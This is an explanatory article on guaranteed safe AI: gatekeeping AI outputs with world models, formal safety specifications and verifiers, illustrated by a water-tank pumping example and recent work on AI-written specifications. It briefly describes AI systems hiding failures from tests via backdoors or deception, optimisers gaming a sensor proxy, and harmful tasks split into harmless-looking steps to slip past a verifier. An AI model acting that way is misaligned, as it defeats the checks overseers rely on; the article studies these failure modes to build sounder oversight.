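# Guaranteed safe AI: simulating the effects of AI outputs and requiring formal proofs of safety

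## Two ways to check an AI system's output before acting on it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which people act on an AI system's output only after a separate procedure has given it a quantitative safety assurance. The output might be a plan for rerouting electricity around a damaged line, a program, or a controller, which is a rule for setting valves or motors based on sensor readings. The person deciding whether to use the output usually cannot follow how the AI arrived at it, and the AI's answer about whether it is safe would be just as doubtful. The check therefore evaluates what would happen if people used the output, rather than the AI's reasons for it.

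The two main ways to check an AI system's output before acting on it are simulation and formal proof. In a simulation, engineers write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, put the output into it, run it many times and record how often harm occurs. In a formal proof, a person or a program shows, in steps that a machine can check, that harm cannot occur in such a model, or cannot occur more often than some limit. A simulation is usually quicker to set up, but it gives only an estimate. A proof covers every case that the model allows, but it may be very hard to find. Both methods can give wrong answers about the real world if the model is inaccurate.

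### World model, safety specification, verifier

The vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their framework has three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world if someone acted on a given output. It has to cover alternatives, such as what follows if the operator does A and what follows if the operator does B. In this framework the world model is separate from the AI, and ideally people can read and criticise it. Newcomers easily confuse it with the representation of the world that a neural network learns in training. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber for *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, admitted he had been confused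 about this for the first half hour. The world model also doesn't need to be complete, so one for checking a pump can leave out the weather on another continent.

The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable, often with a limit on the probability of harm. An engineer needs the world model to write a specification that restricts consequences ("the basement stays dry"), which are what people care about. Without it, the engineer could only restrict the output itself ("never open both valves at once").

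The verifier uses the world model to check whether the output meets the specification. A gatekeeper then lets the output take effect only if the verifier accepts it.

Labenz used a self-driving car as an example. A neural network receives eight camera views, a map and a destination, and outputs commands to accelerate, brake or steer. Nobody knows exactly how it gets from one to the other. The world model would be ordinary Newtonian mechanics, with objects that have positions and momentum. The specification might cap how abruptly the car's momentum changes, which rules out collisions and also keeps passengers in their seats. Before each command takes effect, the verifier simulates the result a few time steps ahead in the world model, and if the change in momentum exceeds the cap, the car slows down or pulls over. Goldhaber accepted the example and thought the leading self-driving companies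 already do something similar. Labenz thought it was much less clear how this would work for general-purpose language models, where no one has a world model of comparable quality.

Ammann compared the arrangement with older proposals for "boxing" an AI, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions. Those proposals had a well-known weakness, because an AI that can talk to people can persuade them to act for it. This arrangement instead restricts each proposed action, which must pass the gate before it can affect the world directly. The gate can be used with any AI.

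Under Definition 3.1 of the position paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety assurance that a verifier has produced from a world model and a safety specification. There may be one world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. The definition does not specify how the AI works or how its developers trained it. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk, so somebody has to choose one. Ammann regards this as one of the approach's attractions, because the public can debate a written specification and an explicit threshold, whereas at present a single research team may simply decide that a system is safe enough.

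### Where the framework and its name came from

Much of this predates 2024. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run in which the system breaks the property. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the same idea as E, M ⊨ P, which means that system M satisfies property P in environment E.

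With modern AI, the first difficulty is M. Seshia and colleagues already listed modelling a trained neural network as a major obstacle, and they were thinking of networks with thousands of parameters. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote in a comment under Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proving things about the inside of today's language models is unlikely to be practical, which is why the proposals put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network can compute a solution in any way, as long as it also supplies a proof that the solution meets the specification. Checking the proof takes little computation, even if finding it took a lot.

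The position paper gathers several such proposals besides that of Seshia's group. Christian Szegedy argued for AI that translates ordinary mathematics into statements a machine can check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wanted AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend, even if people can't understand how the systems work. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposed rejecting any action for which some plausible theory of the world predicts serious harm, using a risk estimate that improves with more computation. Dalrymple, whose programme at the British research agency ARIA took up the idea, preferred to have a machine prove that no plausible theory predicts such harm.

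Goldhaber recalled that several of these people noticed how far their agendas had converged when they met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They met again at the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, and the position paper grew out of that meeting. The term "guaranteed safe AI" replaced Tegmark and Omohundro's narrower "provably safe AI", which bgold classed as one strategy within the broader concept in the LessWrong post *Provably Safe AI* (2024). A monthly seminar series that had begun the year as the "Provable AI Safety Seminars" also adopted the broader term. In Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024), the organisers explained that the new name better fitted the range of work they meant to discuss.

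The word "guaranteed" has annoyed people ever since. The engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop and was offered co-authorship, complained under Ammann's post that the plans also include monitoring the system while it runs, which "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Ammann's own position in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is fairly modest: the guarantees concern a model of the world, no model is perfect, and the approach does not cure all AI risk. In late 2025 the field's newsletter changed its name from "Progress in GSAI" to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, partly because "guarantee" does not suggest the Swiss cheese model of safety, which stacks layers of protection that each have holes. The critics are right about the word, because Definition 3.1 requires a number with a stated basis, and that number can be well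 above zero.

### The tank example

Suppose an AI system has proposed a pumping rule for a small water tank, and the owner must decide whether to install it. Each episode starts with the water 2 steps above its target level. Under the AI's rule, the water repeatedly moves one step, rising with probability p = 0.25 and otherwise falling. The episode ends when the water reaches the target (level 0) or overflows (level 10). The owner will accept an overflow in at most 1 of every 5,000 episodes.

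This small example has all three components. The world model describes the random movement of the water, including the value of p. The safety specification is the limit of 1 in 5,000. The verifier can be any procedure that compares the probability of overflow with that limit.

For a tank this simple, pencil and paper will do. Write h(k) for the probability that an episode ends in overflow when the water stands at level k. At the ends, h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1. In between, the water goes up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, so

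h(k) = p · h(k + 1) + (1 − p) · h(k − 1).

Rearranging shows that the gap between h(k) and h(k + 1) is always r times the gap just below it, where r = (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.25, r is 3. The ten gaps between level 0 and level 10 therefore stand in the proportions 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on up to 19,683, and together they add up to 1. The probability of overflow from level 2 is the sum of the lowest two gaps:

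h(2) = (r^2 − 1)/(r^10 − 1) = (9 − 1)/(59,049 − 1) = 8/59,048.

That is about 1.35 in 10,000, or exactly 1 in 7,381. The limit of 1 in 5,000 is 2 in 10,000, so the rule passes. (The formula fails only at p = 0.5, where all the gaps are equal and h(2) is 2/10.)

Hardly any real problem has a formula like this, because a system such as a power grid or a city street has too many parts that affect one another. The tank is useful because we know the right answer and can see how close each method comes to it.

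### Testing, simulation and proof on one scale

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors allow the verifier's assurance to take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the output satisfies the specification. The derivation above is such a proof for the tank, since it ends in a number smaller than 1 in 5,000.

Often nobody can compute the exact probability of harm, but it is possible to prove a sound bound, which is a figure that the true probability cannot exceed under the stated assumptions. A sound bound of 1 in 6,000 would show the tank's owner that the probability is below the limit. A bound of 1 in 100 would be just as sound, but the true probability could still be above or below the limit. In practice, much of the difficulty is in getting bounds tight enough to be useful.

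The weakest form is an estimate that converges on the right answer as the verifier uses more computation. One example is the fraction of simulated episodes that end in overflow, which settles at 1.35 in 10,000 if the tank model runs for long enough. But convergence doesn't guarantee that the estimate is on the right side of the limit at any given moment. After 1,000 simulated episodes, the fraction will most likely be zero.

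"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with separate scales for world models and specifications. Level 0 provides no quantitative assurance, and ordinary tests rank a little higher. Simulation methods rank above those, depending on how much can be said about their error, and formal proof is at the top. Simulation and proof are therefore on the same scale, and a verifier can move up it, for example by adding a proven error margin to a count of simulated overflows. Seshia and colleagues had also avoided a sharp division between the two. They counted simulation as formal verification when it searches for violations of a formal specification, even if it isn't certain to find them.

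The authors ask for level 8 or above for guaranteed safe AI. At lower levels, a test that finds no failure may simply have missed one. Suppose the owner watches 1,000 episodes on the real tank and sees no overflow. A pumping rule that overflows in 4 of every 10,000 episodes, twice the rate the owner tolerates, would pass that test about two times in three. Collecting more episodes solves this problem for a tank, because a tank behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

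Ammann gave The Cognitive Revolution two reasons why testing alone falls short for advanced AI systems. The system might hide its failures during the test, through a backdoor or deliberate deception. And once in use, a powerful system may create situations that no tester thought to try. Ammann's model for doing better is civil engineering. Ammann said that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers have since used theory as well as tests to reach the point where they can give a tiny, well-calibrated probability that a particular bridge will collapse under a particular load.

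A high level on this scale means that the verifier's figure follows reliably from the world model. The world model itself can still be wrong, and in the tank example even a small error matters. If the true value of p is 0.26 instead of 0.25, the same formula gives 2.04 overflows in 10,000 episodes, just over the limit. The owner would then have installed a rule that breaks the specification, despite having a flawless level 10 proof for p = 0.25.

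## Writing down what counts as harm

The tank can overflow despite a flawless proof if the value of p is wrong or if the owner wrote down the wrong requirement. Simulation and proof both check an output against a specification, and neither reveals that the specification leaves out something the owner cares about. This is a minor worry for the tank, since everyone agrees on what an overflow is, but most of the harms people fear from AI are much harder to define.

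### What a specification looks like

The tank's limit concerns the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), mention probabilistic computation tree logic as one suitable language for such limits. In that language the owner would write

P≤0.0002 [ F overflow ]

where F means "at some time in the future".

Other rules concern the order of events. "The pump never starts until the inlet valve is open" becomes

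(not pump_on) U valve_open

with U for "until". Even this short translation contains a trap. The standard U also requires the valve to open eventually, so a system that stays switched off for ever breaks the rule. An engineer who only wants to forbid an early start needs a different operator, the "weak until".

A specification can also compare the output with doing nothing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme, Ammann gives the example of capping the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Suppose the tank currently has a float valve that lets it overflow in 1 of 1,000 episodes. The AI's pumping rule, at 1 in 7,381, would prevent most of those floods. But if the float valve failed in only 1 of 20,000 episodes, the AI's rule would nearly triple the risk while still meeting the owner's limit of 1 in 5,000.

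The owner must also decide whether to limit how often harm happens, limit its average cost per episode, or ban it outright. Suppose there are two pumps. The fast pump overflows in 1 of 7,381 episodes and floods a server room, at a cost of £50,000. The slow pump overflows in 1 of 1,000 episodes, but only as a trickle that costs £200 to mop up. A limit of 1 overflow in 5,000 episodes allows the fast pump and rules out the slow one. A limit of £1 on the expected loss per episode does the opposite, because the fast pump's expected loss is £6.77 and the slow pump's is £0.20. An absolute ban on overflows rules out both, since in this model a run of bad luck can always raise the water to the top.

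Some safety researchers nevertheless want something close to a ban. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a safety claim should cover all foreseen states of the system and its environment, whereas keeping losses below a tolerable probability is risk management, which has a different goal. But such a claim doesn't cover states that nobody foresaw, so a ban that holds in a crude model may protect people less than a one-in-a-million limit on the probability of harm in a careful model.

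### The scale from level 0 to level 7

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in writing them. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A company releases a chatbot without stating what it must not do |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety | Paid raters mark answers as harmful or harmless |
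| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A second language model applies the rule "don't help anyone commit a crime" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The tank's overflow limit, or a drone that must stay inside a certain region |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply some concepts | "Never drive within a metre of a pedestrian", with a network to recognise pedestrians |
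| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | A driving code of several hundred AI-drafted clauses that engineers have read |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of causing harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None exists |

Level 3 is routine in control engineering, where engineers write formal conditions for collision avoidance in robots and for the software in medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues also list some easy targets with large benefits, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

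Their longer examples show how quickly specifications become harder to write. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the Rust version lacks certain kinds of security holes, which is close to something a machine can check. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, which describes a good doctor but is far from a formula.

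### Why it must be possible to satisfy a specification

AI researchers often express goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score for the system to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this in a safety specification only if the score has an upper bound, to relieve the pressure to keep optimising. Suppose the tank's pump supplies a greenhouse and the AI earns one point per litre delivered. The score has no maximum, so the AI always has a reason to run the motor hotter or take more of the neighbours' water. If the specification is instead "at least 500 litres a day, and at most 1 overflow in 5,000 episodes", the AI gains nothing more once its pumping rule meets both conditions.

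The pressure matters because most specifications rely on a proxy, something easier to define and measure than harm itself. The tank's owner might define an overflow as a signal from a moisture sensor on the floor. With ordinary pumping rules, the sensor gets wet when the tank overflows and stays dry otherwise. But suppose 1 in 100,000 possible rules sends the overflow down the far wall, where it misses the sensor. An engineer who tries a dozen rules will almost certainly not find one. An AI that searches ten million rules for those with the fewest alarms will find about a hundred and rank them near the top. The AI doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because the search favours rules that make the overflow miss the sensor.

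This is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 and which is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A bounded specification only partly solves the problem. The search can stop at a rule that really meets the limit if such rules are easy to find, but if they are very rare, most of the rules that pass will be ones that fool the sensor. A more powerful search therefore needs a more accurate specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly warns that, even with a single person whose preferences are fixed and well defined, a subtle mistake in the specification can produce unacceptable results if the AI optimises rigidly for its literal meaning.

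### A chatbot that never gives harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues use this requirement to show how hard the general problem is. A first attempt at a formula might be

P(harm | the user gets the advice) − P(harm | the user gets no answer) ≤ 1 in 1,000,000.

Almost every part of it causes trouble.

Calculating the probabilities requires a world model. Recommending ibuprofen is reasonable for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. The model would have to include the user's health, what the user will do with the answer, and its effects on everybody else. An engineer could try to avoid this by forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult if the network is a black box. A chatbot that didn't know its advice was harmful would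 also pass the check.

"Harm" is also vague. If someone leaves a steady job on the chatbot's advice, earns less and is happier, reasonable people will disagree about whether the advice was harmful. Checking against several specifications at once, or against a probability distribution over them, can accommodate some of this disagreement, but the model of the user would still be missing.

It is also unclear what counts as one piece of advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some harmful tasks can be split into subtasks that are each harmless. A verifier that checks one answer at a time could approve every step of such a task.

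Finally, the comparison with "no answer" depends on what the user would do instead, which might be to ask a doctor or a worse chatbot. Dropping the comparison simplifies the specification, but then a chatbot that refuses every question satisfies it.

### Ways round the difficult concepts

Engineers can sometimes specify the whole system instead of the component that uses the difficult concept. Nobody knows how to write a formula over camera pixels for "correctly recognises a pedestrian", but Labenz's example, "the car does not hit anyone", is far easier. Seshia's group has long recommended specifying the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues would give a self-driving car a ranked "rulebook" for the situations its designers planned for, plus a smaller core of safety rules for everything else. A pharmacy could similarly require that no order above the maximum dose leaves the building, without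 checking what its chatbot writes. This would stop those orders but wouldn't protect a customer who follows the chatbot's bad advice at home.

Another option is a cautious condition, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The tank's owner could apply the limit of 1 in 5,000 to level 6 instead of level 10. By the same formula, the water reaches level 6 in 8/728 of episodes, or 1 in 91. The AI's rule would fail this test by a wide margin, even though its overflows are within the limit. Cautious conditions are easier to write and check, but they reject some good outputs. As an extreme case, some researchers have proposed AI systems with no incentive to influence the outside world or even learn about it, but these would be much less useful.

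At level 4, a neural network defines concepts such as "pedestrian", and the rest of the specification stays in logic. The proof therefore covers only what the network recognises as a pedestrian. If the network fails to recognise a person in a carnival costume, the car can satisfy the formula and still hit them, so Goodhart's law applies to the network's mistakes. Learning the whole specification from human behaviour has a further problem, because several different reward functions usually fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. Bengio's proposal also relies on learning, since it treats harm as a variable that the AI infers from data.

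### Turning intentions into formulas

Even when the concepts are clear, someone has to translate them into a formal language, and AI systems now do much of this work. The best evidence of how well they do it comes from software, where requirements are usually much clearer than "do no harm".

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the task as translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. These range from individual tests, through contracts that a verifier proves for every possible input, to specialised languages from which a tool generates the program. In Lahiri's first example, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A language model will usually pick one reading without mentioning the other.

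A specification can be too strict and reject correct programs, or too loose and accept wrong ones. (Researchers call these errors failures of soundness and completeness, but Lahiri and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) use the two words in opposite ways.) Looseness is easy to miss. Expert reviewers had labelled a GPT-4 specification for finding the elements two lists share as "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result would always pass. Automated tests exposed the mistake, and the corrected specification also required every shared element to appear in the result.

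Only the user knows what they meant, so no program can settle whether a specification is right, but software can make it easier for the user to check. TiCoder, for example, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to say which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they correctly evaluated AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

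AI-written specifications can look excellent compared with human ones. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with hand-written specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote arguably valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. The agents also did the judging, although the researchers inspected the best agent's output.

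The results are much worse when the AI can see a faulty program while writing the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. For the 903 faulty programs, the models produced a usable specification that matched the requirement only about a quarter of the time. This probably underestimates what AI can do, since the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode and could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated answers. But some of the errors were the most dangerous kind for a gatekeeper, because they let faulty programs through. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 faulty programs passed verification, and for 27 of them the specification contained the same mistake as the program.

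One remedy is to hide the output from whoever writes its specification, but this can make the specification harder to prove. On correct programs, the verifier could prove only 9% of the specifications that the models wrote from the requirement and the function's signature, compared with 23% of those they wrote from the code alone. Without the code, a model lacks details that the verifier needs, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. A compromise might be to fix the requirement first and let the AI see the code only to add these details. Wang and colleagues tried a two-stage method along those lines, but it barely helped on faulty programs until they added rounds of repair.

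### Auditing what the AI wrote

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation for auditing. One model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, so it cannot fill gaps with what the user probably meant. A second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the back-translation described removing the last.

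The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. In the tests using the programming language Dafny, all 182 defective pairs came with programs that passed formal verification, so the verifier did not detect the defects. The method's average of two rates, the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones caught, was between 87.9% and 93.1% depending on the language. A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For specifications in Lean, the new method caught 88.4% of the bad ones, while a single model with a list of common errors and harmless rewrites caught 95.9%. Someone guarding against serious harm might accept more false alarms in order to catch more bad specifications.

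Ambiguity in the original wording needs a different check. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) checked 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, such as an alarm that must sound if the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. They had a language model translate each requirement into formulas five times, then used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy formulas, to test whether the translations were equivalent. Twelve requirements had conflicting translations. For example, translations of a temperature range of 33 to 40°C differed on whether 33 and 40 themselves were allowed. After the model rewrote the twelve requirements, all the translations agreed. Agreement doesn't show that the model chose the reading the engineers wanted, so the tool leaves the final wording to a person.

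Human reviewers also miss errors in specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared human review with attempts to prove theorems about AI-written specifications, using a test set in which 14 specifications had errors. Only review caught 9 of these, and in each case the prover had already completed a proof of the wrong statement. Only the proof attempts caught another 2, which had passed review. Both methods caught the remaining 3. Since each method caught errors the other missed, there is good reason to use both.

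Ammann expects this work to become more important as AI gets better at finding proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions that people must still check. ARIA therefore funds tools that help people state their goals, including knowledge they have never put into words. It also funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

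### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The tank's owner can choose 1 in 5,000 because the owner pays for the damage. For an AI system that could hurt strangers, Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A government could set these criteria as a curve giving the tolerable yearly frequency of accidents of each size.

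AI companies largely set their own safety thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their rules on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to additional expected harm at severe scale, OpenAI's described what a model could do, and Anthropic had dropped the category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. The researchers propose common minimum standards based on the extra harm that AI causes. They calculate this by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the equivalent figure without AI. Their figures for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people,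 or to over $1 billion in damage, but they don't set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

ARIA has treated the choice as a research problem. The October 2024 call for proposals under its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) covered "sociotechnical integration", and the official grant notice included the question of which processes would best help people deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. ARIA chose six teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on specifications from public deliberation, Cullen O'Keefe leads one on AI that follows the law, and Markus Brill leads one on combining people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

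*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which Brill also co-authored, studies how a group can decide which options are acceptable, leaving the final choice among them for later. An option may fail because too few people approve of it, because it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, the researchers adapt a voting rule that gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. Suppose 100 households vote on ten ways of operating a dam. If 25 households downstream all reject a plan and all prefer the same eight other plans to it, they can block it even if the remaining 75 approve of it.

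When the only question is what number to set, the choice between median and mean matters. Suppose five residents propose limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. The median is 1 in 5,000. If the least cautious resident says 1 in 10 instead, the median stays the same, but the mean jumps to about 1 in 50.

Choosing a voting rule leaves open who gets a vote and whether the group should consider the AI system at all. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public involved from the first decision, which is whether to use AI for a particular purpose. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each affected group gets, for example through a council with expert advisers.

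## Building a world model and testing its accuracy

Even with the right specification, a small error in p was enough to put the tank's pumping rule just over the limit. With a larger error, such as a true p of 0.30 instead of 0.25, the tank formula gives about 9.3 overflows in 10,000 episodes, more than four times the limit. Neither simulation nor proof would reveal the error, because both take p from the world model, which predicts only about 1.35 overflows in 10,000 episodes.

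### From black boxes to physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on the same principle as specifications, from level 0 to level 5.

At level 0, there is no world model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data. At level 1, the owner trains a neural network on the tank's logs and uses it as a simulator. The simulator produces plausible water levels, but nobody can find p by inspecting it. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, which describe what affects what. The owner can test the system by checking whether it gives enough weight to models people have already written, such as the one in which the water moves one step up or down. At level 3, human experts have audited the causal models in full. At level 4, someone has formally proved that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.

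Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. Such a specification could restrict the output itself but not its consequences, so level 5 offers the most certainty but covers the fewest harms.

Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because engineers who understand an aircraft model have rarely proved that it follows from physics. Level 3 is a better description, and it also fits the tank.

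Economies and ecosystems are too complicated to model entirely by hand. One option is to have a language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is a program with some random steps. People can read such a program, so it can reach level 3 if experts audit all of it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a loop in which a language model writes the program from observations, a verifier looks for inconsistencies and violations of the specification, and the language model revises it. The AI agent then acts and collects new observations, and the loop repeats. The observations are essential because a program with p = 0.25 can be consistent even when the true value is 0.30.

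A single system can use models with different levels of rigor. For example, a self-driving car might have a very rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of pedestrians.

### Sound abstractions

A sound abstraction is a simplified model of a system that leaves out detail but still allows, in coarser terms, everything the system can do.

Suppose the real tank is 100 cm deep and each level in the model covers 10 cm, so level 3 runs from 30 cm to just under 40 cm. The water can rise by up to 12 cm in one step, so it can go from 39 cm, in level 3, to 51 cm, in level 5. A model in which the water moves only one level at a time omits this jump. That makes the model unsound, and the real tank could flood even if a proof based on the model rules it out.

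A sound model has to allow the jump from level 3 to level 5. It will then also allow two such jumps in a row, from level 3 to level 7, although real water that starts below 40 cm can't reach 64 cm in two steps. A sound model can therefore raise false alarms, but if the water never reaches the top in any run of the model, it can't reach the top of the real tank either.

At level 4, this relation has to hold down to fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest working in modules, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Whether anyone could do this came into dispute after Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable.

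Steve Omohundro replied in the LessWrong comments on the essay that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each engineering discipline has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter answered that the approximations linking one layer to the next are local and rely on experiments, so someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. A third commenter thought that an impossibly powerful computer would get the freezing point right, but noted that existing supercomputers seemed able to simulate only about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus, while an oxygen nucleus has 16.

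Nobody has a literal level 4 model of a tank of water, but engineers can prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed engineering model and rely on measurements for the rest.

### Nondeterministic models of people

A nondeterministic model lists possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A proof about such a model must cover every outcome on the list.

Suppose a caretaker sometimes empties a bucket into the tank, at most once per episode, raising the water by one level. The owner could assign a probability to this event. If it happens at the start of 1 in 10 episodes, the tank overflows in 1.66 of 10,000 episodes and the AI's pumping rule passes. If it happens at the start of half the episodes, the tank overflows in 2.88 of 10,000 and the rule fails. Whether the rule passes therefore depends on a guess about how often the caretaker adds water, and that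 may change.

In a nondeterministic model, the caretaker may empty the bucket at any moment or not at all, and the rule must meet the limit in every case. The worst moment is the start, because waiting gives the water time to reach its target and end the episode. The water then effectively starts at level 3, and the probability of overflow is 26/59,048, or 4.4 in 10,000. The verifier rejects the rule, and the owner didn't have to guess the caretaker's habits.

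Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. People also adapt to the system. Human drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars, so measurements of how often they brake or cut in can go out of date if they were taken before the cars arrived. A model in which other drivers may brake or cut in at any time doesn't depend on those measurements.

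The list of possibilities still needs limits. If it includes everything the caretaker could do, such as leaving a hose running in the tank, no pumping rule can be proved safe. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to include, and the proof doesn't cover the rest.

### Held-out data and calibration

The basic test of a world model is held-out prediction, in which engineers fit the model to part of their data and compare its predictions with the rest.

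A world model lets the tank's owner calculate the frequency of a rare accident from plentiful data about ordinary movements. About 7,200 observed steps are enough to estimate p to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. An episode lasts about four steps, so the owner needs roughly 1,800 episodes. Measuring the overflow rate directly would take far longer, because the modelled tank overflows only once in 7,381 episodes.

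But the calculation assumes that p is the same at every level. Suppose the inlet valve tends to stick when the tank is nearly full, so that p is 0.5 at levels 7, 8 and 9. The probability of overflow is then 1 in 820, nine times the modelled figure. Yet the water reaches level 7 in only 1 of 273 episodes, or six or seven of 1,800. Fewer than 1 in 250 steps take place at these levels, so the model's score on held-out data would barely change.

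Engineers can also check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated model gives many events a probability of 25%, about a quarter of them occur. With the sticky valve, the water rises in about 25.1% of all steps, so the tank model looks well calibrated overall. The owner could notice the problem only by checking each level separately, with enough data from the top of the tank.

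A third check is to train several models and see where they disagree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this can fail. They trained models of a simulated car on 1,500 journeys, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement among the models stayed low even in the slippery zone, and a safety filter that relied on disagreement let the car hit an obstacle. The models had all learned from the same data, so they made the same mistake. Comparing the predictions with the car's actual motion did reveal the error, but only once the car was in the zone.

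### Prediction under interventions

An AI system may recommend something that nobody has tried before, and then good predictions of past data may be worth very little.

Suppose the tank stands outdoors. For years a caretaker has switched on the pump whenever it rained, without recording the weather. Rain adds 2 cm of water an hour and the pump removes 1 cm. The logs therefore show the water rising by 1 cm an hour when the pump is on and staying level when it is off. A model fitted to these logs will predict held-out logs perfectly, but it will also imply that the pump raises the water. An AI that plans with this model will leave the pump off to keep the water down, so in the next storm the water will rise twice as fast as it did under the caretaker.

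Switching the pump on and off at random for a few weeks would correct the model, but more logs of the same kind wouldn't. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives two conditions under which logs alone are enough: no hidden factor may influence both the choice of action and the result, and the logs must contain enough examples of every relevant action. The caretaker's logs break both conditions, as do many videos of people that developers now use to train models for robots. Nobody logged the actions in these videos, so a second model has to infer them, and its mistakes become part of the world model.

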